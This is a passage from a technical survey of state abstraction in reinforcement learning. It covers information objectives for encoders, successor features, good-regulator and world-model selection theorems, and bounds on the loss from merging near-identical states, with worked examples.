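- inverse information, I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), which is high if a pair of labels reveals the action the agent took between them

They proved that every encoding that maximises forward information is value-sufficient for all reward functions on states. They argue that the labels from such an encoding predict the future as well as the full states do. If the labels lost information about later rewards, they would also lose information about the states that produce those rewards, and the encoding would not maximise the objective. So given the label and the action, the full state adds nothing to the prediction of future reward. The proof assumes data that cover every state and action, and networks that model the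 probabilities exactly. It counts rewards only from the next step on.

Maximising state-only information gives no such guarantee. The four-state game described earlier is a counterexample, because merging s₀ and s₃ halves the return but leaves state-only information unchanged. These two states each lead to s₁ or s₂ depending on the action, and s₁ and s₂ each lead to s₀ or s₃. With random actions, all four states are equally common. The uncertainty about the next state is then 2 bits, or 1 bit if the current state is known, so the state-only information is 1 bit. Merging s₀ and s₃ reduces the two uncertainties to 1.5 bits and 0.5 bits, and the difference is still 1 bit. Merging does reduce forward information, from 2 bits to 1.

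An encoding that maximises inverse information can also halve the return. In Rakelly and colleagues' traffic-light example, the car doesn't affect the light's colour, so the encoding can drop the colour and still reveal whether the car stopped or went. Requiring the encoding to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help, because the reward at the light is the same for both colours and only the next reward differs.

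Forward information has the opposite weakness, since it keeps everything predictable, relevant or not. Suppose an agent can go left or right into one of two corridors, and both open onto the same room. The corridors have identical successors, so they can share a label for every reward function on states. But the agent's action predicts which corridor comes next, so an encoding that maximises forward information gives them different labels. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that any encoding sufficient for all tasks contains at least as much information as the smallest one that maximises forward information. If the conjecture is about optimal policies, the corridors appear to be a counterexample.

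They also tested the objectives on a video game called *catcher*, in which a paddle moves sideways to catch falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent on its output. With inverse information, the agents learned more slowly and ended with lower scores, and the researchers could not accurately recover the fruit's position from the encoding. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. Encoders trained on state-only information predicted the gripper's state about as well as chance, and the best an agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. In both versions, forward information worked at least as well as training the agent directly on images.

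When the researchers filled the background with randomly coloured circles, the gap widened and direct training did poorly. They expect that a more complex moving background could also harm the forward encoder, because a network of limited size might use its capacity to predict the background.

The experimenters had to add a penalty for retaining information to make inverse information fail, because an encoder that keeps the whole image also maximises that objective. They tuned the penalty so that it did not worsen the prediction of actions. The theorem proves only that some encodings that maximise the objective are insufficient, and the penalty made training more likely to produce one of them. The state-only encoder failed without a penalty.

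In a further test, the researchers trained networks to predict nearly optimal action values directly from each encoding. The average errors were roughly the same for sufficient and insufficient encodings, but the insufficient ones produced worse policies. The researchers attribute this to small errors in a few states, which can change which action looks best.

### Rewards built from a few features

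Designers can also restrict the reward class itself. A common choice is to allow only weighted sums of d features of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

The d weights then specify the task. For a policy π, the successor feature ψᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of feature i after taking a in s and following π. Since rewards add up, the value of the action is w₁ψ₁(s, a) + … + w_dψ_d(s, a). An agent that has learned these totals can evaluate the same policy for a new task by changing only the weights. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that if each state has its own feature, successor features become the older "successor representation", which records expected visits to every state. In that case, the class contains every reward function on states.

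Evaluating an old policy on a new task doesn't make it optimal for that task. Universal successor features deal with this by training a family of policies in advance that covers every reward function in the span of the features. For a related method, *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves that when a reward function is outside the span, the agent follows a policy that is optimal for the closest reward function in the span, with closeness measured over the states and actions in the data. This approximation gives two endings with the same features the same reward, however different their true rewards are.

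*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) relaxes the restriction to weighted sums. Its method records how often each value of a feature will occur, whereas successor features record only the average. These frequencies are enough to compute value functions for any reward that depends on the feature, linearly or not.

Sometimes the environment makes a few features sufficient for all rewards. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) considers transition probabilities of the form

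P(s′ | s, a) = χ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + χ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′).

The expected reward on the next step then depends on the reward function only through the d sums Σ μᵢ(s′)R(s′), taken over the next states s′. Successor features built on the μᵢ therefore give optimal policies for every reward function. The tree without slips is the worst case for this method because every move leads to a state that no other move reaches, so the formula needs 2,097,150 terms.

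Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, works out which d features are best on average when d features can't cover all the tasks. The paper considers three kinds of random task: reaching a random goal, collecting random rewards in every state, and collecting a few rewards scattered at random. The same features are best for all three. The analysis penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, typically the one that gathered the data. An action's advantage is its value minus the reference policy's average value in the same state. Ollivier shows that the loss from misjudging action values is proportional to the mean squared error in the advantages. An error that raises the values of all actions in a state equally therefore causes no loss, for the same reason that states with identical successors can share a label despite having different rewards.

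The best features are the reward functions that produce the largest advantages for their size. In deterministic environments with a discount factor γ close to 1, these are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*. The operator Δ⁻¹ maps a reward function to its action values under the reference policy, and (Δ⁻¹)* is the adjoint, which corresponds to running the process backwards. These features capture long-range differences in reward, while the best features for γ close to 0 capture short-range differences.

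On the tree, this criterion does not favor any features over others. Suppose the reference policy tosses a coin at each turn, γ is close to 1, and the game restarts after each ending. Apart from a constant, any reward function on the endings is a weighted sum of 1,048,575 patterns, one for each non-empty set of turns. A pattern gives +1 if the number of left turns in its set is even and −1 if it is odd. For each pattern, the agent's choice affects the expected reward only at the last turn in the set, and the size of this effect is the same for all patterns. Any 20 independent features therefore capture the same average share of the possible improvement, 20/1,048,575. For rewards without structure, the dimension of the class matters a great deal to an agent that describes its tasks by features, even though 20 labels are enough to carry out any plan.

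Ollivier's results hold when the penalty is large enough to keep the agent close to the reference policy. It is unclear how well they apply with weaker penalties, and the paper gives no algorithm for learning the best features.

### Merging states by their outcomes

In a 2026 paper reporting work finished in 2021, Vereecken and colleagues use a linear reward class to decide which states to merge. Each reward is a weighted sum of features they call outcomes, such as "stepped onto a green tile" and "stepped onto a red tile", and each task has its own weights. Two states, even from different tasks, are outcome-equivalent if every sequence of actions produces the same expected outcomes at each step from both.

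They prove that merging outcome-equivalent states preserves optimal behaviour in what they call plannable environments, where a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as any policy. All deterministic environments are plannable. For a policy to carry over from one task to the other, the tasks must also give the outcomes the same weights.

Their counterexample for other environments has two tasks. In both, action b gives a reward of 1 immediately. In the first task, action a leads to a state where either action gives 1. In the second, a leads with equal probability to one of two states, where one action gives 2 and the other gives 0, and the correct action differs between the states. Any fixed sequence that begins with a earns 1 on average in both tasks, so the two starting states are outcome-equivalent. But in the second task, an agent that takes a and then sees which state it is in before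 acting always earns 2. An agent that learned to take b in the first task, where the actions tie, would earn only 1 by doing the same in the second. Raising the reward for b to 1.5 in both tasks removes the tie. The starting states are still outcome-equivalent, but the best action is now b in the first task and a in the second, so no policy that merges the two states is optimal in both. As with slips in the tree, comparing fixed sequences misses what an agent gains by seeing the state before it chooses an action.

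Vereecken and colleagues measured how much merging their rule allows on small deterministic grids with six cells, up to two obstacles and one goal. The 660 possible tasks had 2,544 states in total, but only 370 different labels. Considering sequences of more than six actions did not distinguish any more states. Limiting the sequences to three actions reduced the number of labels to 217, but the guarantee no longer held. Since the only reward is for reaching the goal, four labels indicating the best direction would be enough to act optimally in all of these tasks, but assigning them would require solving the tasks first.

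## What success at many goals forces an agent to represent

The results so far show which tasks an agent can perform with a given encoding. Other results, called selection theorems, show which differences between situations an agent must respond to if it performs well.

### The good regulator theorem

An early and much-cited example comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in a random state S and a regulator that responds with an action R. Together these determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). For a heating system, S could be the temperature outside, R the setting of the heater and Z the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

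H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy. The regulator would therefore do better if it always chose the action with the more common outcome, so an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator could still choose among them at random, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the action R is a function of the state S, as the theorem states.

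Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) describes a case with three equally likely states. If the regulator chooses its action by coin toss in one state, one outcome has probability 5/6 and the other 1/6, so the outcome's entropy is 0.65 bits. If it always takes the better action in that state, the entropy falls to zero.

Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only that R is a function of S. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also fits this definition, and Harwood points out that such a regulator is optimal in some systems. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it doesn't need to infer that state. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would score almost perfectly.

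Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently, but their proof does not support this. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They offer a different theorem, about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates well.

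### A summary made before the task is known

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) repairs the result in two stages. It first changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility, and lets the regulator see only some data X instead of the state S. The best action then depends on the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without unnecessary variation treats them alike, and its behavior depends on X only through the posterior.

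Harwood proves a matching result for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). He stresses that such theorems describe behaviour and that the regulator need not calculate a posterior internally.

In the second stage, Wentworth adds a bottleneck. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M and loses access to X. Later it receives a second piece of data Y, which determines the "game" it has to play, and it chooses R using only M and Y. Wentworth requires the regulator to play every game optimally and M to contain as little information as possible. He also requires a sufficiently rich set of games, which means:

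If P(S | x) ≠ P(S | x′) for two values x and x′, then for at least one y the optimal way to choose R after x differs from the optimal way after x′.

The proof is short if we assume each game has a unique optimal response. The regulator's strategy is its list of responses, one for each y.

- If x and x′ have the same posterior, they have the same optimal strategy. Giving them different summaries would store information for no benefit, so the smallest M gives them the same one.
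- If they have different posteriors, richness supplies a game in which their optimal responses differ. The regulator can respond differently only if the summaries differ.

Two observations therefore have the same summary exactly when they have the same posterior. M can encode the posterior in any way, but the encoding must preserve all the information in it.

For example, let X be a barometer reading in the morning and S be whether it rains. The regulator later learns the penalty c for carrying an umbrella, on a scale where the penalty for getting wet is 1. It should carry the umbrella when the probability of rain is above c. If c is always ½, then M needs only one bit, and readings that imply a 60% and a 90% chance of rain can share a summary. If c is sometimes ¾, those readings need different summaries. If c can be anything between 0 and 1, M has to record the exact probability of rain.

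In the terms used earlier, M is an encoding of X and the games are the reward class. Richness makes the posterior the coarsest policy-sufficient encoding. A single game can satisfy the richness condition. Suppose the agent must state the probability of rain as a number q, and receives a penalty of (q − 1)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. Its best answer is its posterior probability of rain, so every posterior has a different optimal action. As with the bound on labels, the result depends on how many different responses are optimal.

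The theorem also depends on the bottleneck. Without pressure to limit storage, the regulator could keep the barometer reading. If it knew in advance that c was ½, it could store its decision about the umbrella and discard the forecast.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a selection theorem for agents that act over many steps. The agent chooses its actions based on a goal it is given, such as "reach this state, then take that action". If its probability of success is close to the best possible for every goal up to a certain length, one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

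The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes exactly, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. Every state must also be reachable from every other.

To find the probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′, the method gives the agent a goal that requires it to take a in s a total of n times. With its first move, the agent commits to predicting either that s′ will follow at most k times or that it will follow more than k times. It achieves the goal only if this prediction comes true.

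Suppose p = 0.3 and n = 100. The number of times s′ follows has a median of 30, so the best bet is "more than k" for k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards. Testing the agent on the goal for every k and noting where it switches bets shows that p is about 0.3. An agent that is slightly worse than optimal may switch a little early or late, because the two bets are almost equally good near the median. A larger n reduces this error. For an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, testing every transition with n = 100 takes 10 × 2 × 10 × 101 = 20,200 goals.

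The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone who knows the agent is competent can extract one from its choices. The agent could in principle store a list of 20,200 answers and no table of probabilities.

The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out terminal states and therefore most of the Pac-Man examples. If the game never restarts, Pac-Man can't walk into the ghost 100 times to see which ending follows, so the theorem doesn't imply that a competent player distinguishes between different endings. The theorem can apply if the game restarts after each death and the goals refer to individual endings. Santiago Cifuentes extends the result to randomised policies and partly observed environments in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

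### Good performance on average

Richens and colleagues require competence at every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces this with good average performance over the betting goals, and allows the agent to choose at random. The measure of performance is regret, the fraction of the best achievable success probability that the agent misses. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret is

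w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

An agent with low regret therefore rarely picks the worse side, except when the bet is close to a coin toss. If δ is the average regret over all choices of s, a, s′ and k, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + δ(1 + 2γ)/(4γ),

plus a term of order 1/n. Here γ can be any number between 0 and ½. It divides the bets into those with a margin m of at least γ, where regret limits the agent's mistakes, and the closer ones, where the proof allows the agent to do anything. For each transition, the number of close bets grows only like √n, which produces the first term. With γ = ¼, n = 10,000 and an average regret of 1%, the bound is about 0.03.

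An average error of 0.03 is small only if there are few states. In an environment with N states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 1/N. Guessing that every probability is zero therefore gives an average error of 1/N, which is 0.001 if N = 1,000. The bound improves on this guess only if the average regret is below 1/N.

An agent that knows nothing about the environment can get close to that level. It always bets on "at most k" and then acts at random, with no time limit, until it has made its n attempts. Most states almost never follow a given action, so this is the right bet for nearly all the goals. For large n, its average regret is at most about 1/N. So in an environment with very many states, an agent can have low average regret on these goals while knowing almost nothing about the environment. Richens and colleagues' stricter assumption rules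 this agent out, because it does badly on goals about likely transitions.

### How the tasks decide which distinctions matter

Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state and have to rely on memory. For these results, the evaluation must include enough bets where one answer is clearly right and enough where the other is, so an agent can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

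Suppose that two histories end in the same observation and leave the agent's memory in the same condition. Suppose also that some event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. The agent has to bet on the event in the same way both times, so its two probabilities of choosing the wrong side add up to 1. Its average regret over the pair is then at least

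2γ / (1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.4, this is 44%. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, the agent's average regret is at least 4.4%, regardless of how it was trained.

The same reasoning applies to a fixed encoding that merges the two histories. It also shows why an agent's tasks, as well as its competence, determine what it has to represent. Nayebi proves that if two agents' regret on the same tasks approaches zero, and neither memory keeps more distinctions than those tasks require, their memories must match up to a relabelling. This holds only for the histories the evaluation covers.

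The form of the tasks also affects what can be recovered from the agent's choices. An optimal bet on whether an event will happen shows only whether its probability is above ½, so events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same bets. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. That chance takes K evenly spaced values, which serve the same purpose as the varying burden of carrying an umbrella. The mean squared error of the recovered probability is then at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the average regret on these choices. For an agent with no regret and K = 10, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

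Some facts about an environment make no difference to any of these tasks. For example, a machine with two buttons and a light could work in two ways. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides whether the light comes on, whichever button one presses. In the other, the toss decides which button turns it on. If someone presses a button and the light comes on, the other button would also have worked in the first version, but not in the second. Each button works half the time in both versions, so the transition probabilities are identical, and an agent can perform perfectly without knowing which machine it has.

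### What a single reward function requires

An agent with only one objective can also carry information about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) draw the transition probabilities of an environment with n states and m actions uniformly at random from all possibilities. The reward depends only on the state and is not constant. They prove that learning the optimal policy then gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

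There are m^n deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state alone. The proof shows that each is equally likely to be the optimal one, in two steps:

- Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth (analytic) function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero on a set with probability zero. For any two policies, one can construct an environment where their values differ, so ties have probability zero.
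- For any two policies, one can swap the effects of their actions in every state where they disagree. This turns each environment in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is optimal. The swap doesn't change the probability of a set of environments, so the two policies are equally likely to be optimal.

Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the set of possible environments by a factor of m^n, which is n log m bits of information. The result holds for discounted rewards, long-run average rewards and, except in a special case with a single step, rewards over a fixed period.

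With 20 states and 2 actions, this comes to 20 bits, one per state to indicate which action is better there. A full description of the environment takes 760 independent real numbers, so the policy is a very incomplete world model. Harwood and colleagues also show that no other distribution over environments would let the policy carry more than n log m bits. A reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else already reaches this maximum, so a more detailed reward function can't increase the information in the policy.

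For a fixed encoding, the theorem has a discouraging consequence. Suppose one merges the n states into K blocks before drawing the environment. Of the m^n equally likely policies, m^K take the same action throughout each block. The probability that the optimal policy is one of them is

m^K / m^n = m^(K−n).

With 20 states, 10 labels and 2 actions, some policy that reads only the current label is optimal in 2^(−10), or about 0.1%, of environments. If only one pair of states shares a label, the fraction is ½. In the remaining environments, remembering earlier labels doesn't solve the problem, because every action can lead to every state, so a history of labels never reveals the current state with certainty.

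So a very simple reward function can prevent a fixed encoding from supporting an optimal policy if one has to choose the encoding before knowing the environment.

Harwood and colleagues prove their theorem only for deterministic, memoryless optimal policies in fully observed environments. They leave nearly optimal policies and partial observation to future work.

### Random and structured environments

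Environments drawn in this way differ from Pac-Man. Every action has some chance of leading to every state, and the probability of drawing an environment with terminal states is zero. The probability is also zero for environments with pairs of states that have identical successors and that an encoding could safely merge.

When there are many states, the actions are also nearly interchangeable. Suppose half of the n states give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The probability that an action leads to a rewarding state is then ½ on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√(n + 1)). This is 0.11 for 20 states and 0.016 for 1,000. The optimal policy almost certainly violates the encoding, but a wrong action may reduce the reward very little.

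The m^(K−n) result depends on a symmetry in the actions, not on this lack of structure in the transitions. Harwood and colleagues extend their theorem to every probability density over environments that stays the same when the actions are relabeled separately in each state. The argument about encodings applies even more widely. If we randomly relabel the actions in each state of any environment with a single optimal policy, however orderly the environment is, every policy becomes equally likely to be optimal. The probability that the optimal policy respects the encoding is therefore again m^(K−n).

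In a square room of 100 cells with an exit along one whole wall, the best move is the same everywhere, as in Abel's corridor, so a single label for all 100 cells is enough. If we randomly shuffle the four movement buttons separately in each cell, the probability that a single label is enough falls to 4^(−99), or about 2.5 × 10^(−60). The layout and reward are unchanged, but "button 1" can now move the agent in different directions in different cells, which is the same problem as in the two rooms with swapped levers.

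Shuffling the buttons also changes the amount of information in the optimal policy. If the exit is equally likely to be along any of the four walls, the optimal policy contains 2 bits when the buttons work normally, enough to identify the wall, and 200 bits when they are shuffled.

Engineers usually give actions consistent effects. Pressing left moves Pac-Man left wherever there is room, although whether he should go left depends on the ghosts and the pellets. Most practical environments therefore lie somewhere between the orderly room and the shuffled one, and m^(K−n) is too low an estimate for them. But with very many states, even rare exceptions make exact optimality unlikely. Suppose an encoding divides 1,000 states into 10 large blocks, and the best action in each state is the usual one for its block with probability 99%, independently of the other states. The probability that there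 are no exceptions is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, which is still far higher than the formula's 10^(−298) for two actions. A policy that always took the usual action would be wrong in about ten states, and its loss would depend on how often the agent visited them and how much each mistake reduced its reward.

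## How much is lost when near-identical states are merged

An encoding that rules out exactly optimal behaviour may still cost the agent very little. Designers therefore often merge states that are nearly identical and accept a small loss. Two states can be nearly identical in at least three ways:

- in appearance, when a camera or an observer would record almost the same thing in both
- in dynamics, when each action leads into the same blocks with almost the same probabilities
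- in value under a given reward function, when every action has almost the same optimal value Q* in both

States that look alike and have similar dynamics can still have very different values. For example, the earlier endings t₁ and t₂, worth 10 and 0, could be game-over screens that differ by one pixel. If the two screens share a label, every action in either state leads back to that label, so their dynamics are identical. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Li and Bertsekas, 2025) describes a pair of this kind, with costs of 0 and 1 per step and total costs of 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

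Even if two states give the same immediate rewards, a small difference in dynamics can make their values very different. Suppose a safe room gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Another room gives the same reward, but each step has a 1% chance that a trapdoor drops the agent into a pit with no reward. At γ = 0.9, the safe room is worth 10 and the other about 9.2. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 100 and about 50.

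### Merging by action value

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relax the exact conditions for merging. In their main case, two states may share a label only if

|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

With ε = 0, this is the φ_Q* condition. As before, one averages over each block to get a smaller MDP and solves it. The agent then follows the resulting policy in the real environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's loss from any starting state is at most

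2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps:

- The action values in the smaller MDP are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. Averaging over a block changes a value by at most ε, but the smaller MDP averages again at every step, so the errors can add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …
- The action that looks best is therefore nearly best. At worst, the smaller MDP overrates it by ε/(1 − γ) and underrates the truly best action by the same amount, so choosing it costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
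- The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the possible loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 2, and the most any policy could earn is 10. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 and the most any policy could earn is 100, so the bound is uninformative. In general, this happens once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2.

### Whether the bound is tight

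Abel and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound, but a game with five states shows that their upper bound can't be improved by much. The agent starts in a hall with two doors, each leading to a room. The hall and the left room give no reward, the right room gives 0.19, and both rooms lead back to the hall. At γ = 0.9, always going right is worth 0.9 from the hall. Each room also has an annexe, which the agent can't reach from the hall. The left annexe gives 0.091 and leads to the left room, and the right annexe gives 0.09 and leads to the right room.

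The true values are 0.81 for the left room, 0.82 for its annexe, 1.00 for the right room and 0.99 for its annexe, so an encoding that merges each room with its annexe has ε = 0.01. If the planner gives all the weight in each block to the annexe, which the theorem permits, each block in the smaller MDP leads back to itself and gives the annexe's reward forever. The left block then seems to be worth 0.91 and the right block 0.90, so the agent always goes left and earns nothing. Its loss is 0.9, while the bound is 2. As γ approaches 1, the loss in games built this way can reach about half the bound.

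The encoding does no harm here. The hall has its own label, so "go right" is a policy over labels, and a planner that weighted the states the agent visits would find it. The best policy over labels has a smaller bound on its loss. Suppose that in each block the agent takes an action that is optimal in one of the block's states. In any other state of the block, the value of that action and the value of the best action each differ by at most ε from their values in the first state, so the choice loses at most 2ε. Over the whole future, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

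A loss of this size can be unavoidable. If the rooms with swapped levers gave a reward of 0.01 for each correct pull, the agent could never leave its room, and γ were 0.99, every policy that read only the current label would lose at least 0.5 in one of the rooms.

*Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) likewise splits the loss into one part from approximate values and another from making all states in a block share an action. Li and Bertsekas study only the error in the values. Their planner lets each state choose its own action and uses the merged values only to estimate what happens afterwards. If the optimal values within each block differ by at most ε, the estimates are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), even when a state belongs partly to several blocks. Li and Bertsekas call this bound conservative and say it "can be quite poor". The five-state game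 reaches it exactly, since the left room is worth 0.81 and the planner's estimate is 0.91. No tighter bound can therefore depend only on ε and γ, although this one may be far too pessimistic in most environments.

### Other criteria for merging

Abel and colleagues prove bounds for four criteria. In the table, N is the number of states and m the number of actions.

| Quantity that may differ by at most ε between merged states | Bound on the loss |
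|---|---|
| Optimal value of each action | 2ε / (1 − γ)² |
| Reward, and probability of moving into each block | 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³ |
| Boltzmann probability of each action, e^Q*(s, a) / Σ e^Q*(s, b) | 2ε(m/(1 − γ) + εk + k) / (1 − γ)² |
| Each action's share of the total, Q*(s, a) / Σ Q*(s, b) | 2ε(m/(1 − γ) + k) / (1 − γ)² |

The criteria in the last two rows compare actions only within a state. On their own, they would allow endings worth 10 and 1 to be merged even with ε = 0, because all actions are equally good in each ending. Abel and colleagues therefore also assume that the sums in the denominators differ by at most kε between merged states. Their proof for the Boltzmann criterion replaces e^x with 1 + x, which is accurate only for small action values, so the Boltzmann bound is less secure.

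The bound on the loss from merging states with similar rewards and dynamics depends on the number of states, N, because the criterion allows a difference of up to ε in the probability of moving into each block of merged states, and these differences can add up across blocks. With 626 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is vacuous unless ε is below about 2 × 10^-6. Measuring the total difference over all blocks removes N from the bound.

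Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses the total difference. In this thesis, a teacher designs new rewards to help a learner, and in large environments the teacher works with labels. Suppose merged states differ by at most ε_R in reward and ε_T in total transition probability. A learner that is optimal for the designed rewards then loses at most

2ε_R / (1 − γ)² + γε_T / (1 − γ)³

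under the original rewards, if those lie between 0 and 1. (The printed theorem has half of the second term, but the preceding step of the proof gives the full term.) The result also requires the transition probabilities to change very little when one averages them over blocks and then spreads them evenly over the states again.

The proof by Abel and colleagues has a gap, because they claim that similar rewards and dynamics imply similar action values, and the trapdoor is a counterexample. For the safe room, the trapdoor room and the pit, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, their formula puts the values of the two rooms within 3 of each other, but they are about 50 apart. Devidze's argument repairs the proof, so their final bound on the loss still holds.

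Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, consider episodes of a fixed length H. They bound the value an agent can lose per episode by treating each block as a single state:

Hη_R + ½H²η_P,

where η_R is the largest reward gap within a block and η_P the largest total transition gap. With H = 100, a reward gap of 0.001 contributes at most 0.1. Moving a probability of 0.001 from one block to another makes η_P = 0.002, because one probability falls and another rises, and contributes up to 10. Kandemir and Çelikok report that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, and that in the worst case no agent acting through the labels can avoid this cost.

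Their bound grows with the square of the horizon, while Devidze's grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), which acts as the horizon under discounting. Theirs grows more slowly because it compares the value of a whole policy in the two models instead of allowing for a new mistake at every step. With discounting, the same comparison bounds the loss by 2ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95 and with equal rewards, this bound is informative for total transition gaps up to about 0.05, compared with 0.0026 for Devidze's formula.

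Another approach, the bisimulation metric, measures the distance between two states by adding the gap in their immediate rewards to the discounted distance between the states they lead to. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) gives a loss proportional to ε/(1 − γ) when merged states are within ε of each other under such a metric. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a tighter limit on the error in estimated values than an earlier metric gave.

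### What happened in five small environments

Abel and colleagues tested merging by action value with γ = 0.95. They solved each environment exactly, then went through its states in random order and merged them wherever the criterion allowed, weighting the states in each block equally. This shows how much merging is possible, but it isn't a practical way to find an encoding, because once you have solved the environment you don't need a smaller version of it.

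| Environment | Result of merging |
|---|---|
| Upworld: a 10 × 4 grid with rewards only along the top | 40 states become 10 with ε = 0 and no loss |
| NChain: a chain of 10 states where the agent advances or goes back to the start, and 20% of moves have the opposite effect | Fewer states and no loss |
| Minefield: a 10 × 4 grid with a few cells that give no reward | Fewer states and almost no loss |
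| Taxi: 626 states, with the goal of taking passengers to their destinations | Fewer states and no loss at first, then a collapse in value for ε above roughly 0.02 to 0.025 |
| Random: 100 states and 3 actions, each leading to one of two random states | No merging with ε = 0, then a gradual fall in both states and value |

Abel and colleagues attribute the collapse in Taxi to its single goal. Once the encoding merges states the agent must tell apart to finish the task, the agent earns nothing. The random environment has many near-optimal policies, so losing information there reduces value gradually.

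At γ = 0.95, the bound rules out no loss in any environment once ε reaches 0.025. In Taxi, the best policy earns at most about 0.5 from the starting state in the plots by Abel and colleagues, and the bound already allows a loss that large at ε = 0.0006. The agent kept its full value up to about ε = 0.02, more than 30 times higher. The plots for NChain and Minefield extend to ε = 0.1 and 0.2, beyond the range where the bound is informative, and the agents still lost little or nothing. These environments are small and equal weights are a mild choice, so the results don't rule out losses like the one in the five-state game.

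### Endings with small and large reward gaps

For endings, one can find a much better bound than the general one. Suppose an encoding gives all the endings of a game one label and every other state its own. Let g be the largest difference in reward per step between two endings. Their true values then differ by at most g/(1 − γ), and the planner's single value for the label lies somewhere in that range. At worst, the planner overrates the ending it chooses and underrates the one it should have chosen, and these two errors add up to at most the full range. The agent reaches an ending only once, and at least one step into the future, so its loss is at most

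γg / (1 − γ).

With g = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 100. The general bound is 20,000, because the endings' action values differ by up to 1 and the formula assumes the agent can repeat its mistake forever.

The formula doesn't include the number of endings. If the rewards of 5 googolplex deaths all lie within 0.01 of each other, the possible loss from merging them is no greater than from merging two deaths whose rewards differ by 0.01. If two deaths look identical but give rewards of 0 and 1, a planner that rates them equally may choose the wrong one and lose as much as 99. Adding a million more deaths with rewards between 0 and 1 can't increase that loss. As in the game with eight deaths, the encoding can still express the best route, so any loss comes from the planning.

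The number of endings can still affect which mistakes the planner makes. Suppose all endings have equal weight, and one gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. At γ = 0.99, the label seems to be worth 50 if there are two endings and 0.0001 if there are a million. With a million endings, the planner will choose almost any other option.

All of this concerns a single reward function, and two endings with nearly equal rewards under one function may have very different rewards under another. *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2019) describes an extension to agents that face many tasks drawn from one distribution. Some encodings then preserve near-optimal behaviour with high probability, though not necessarily for every task.

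Merging more states also tends to widen the gap. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025), which uses the action-value criterion, notes that its error terms grow as the encoding becomes coarser. If the endings' rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n rewards is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.33 for two endings, 0.78 for eight and 0.999998 for a million.

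## What optimal policies do when one ending is split into many

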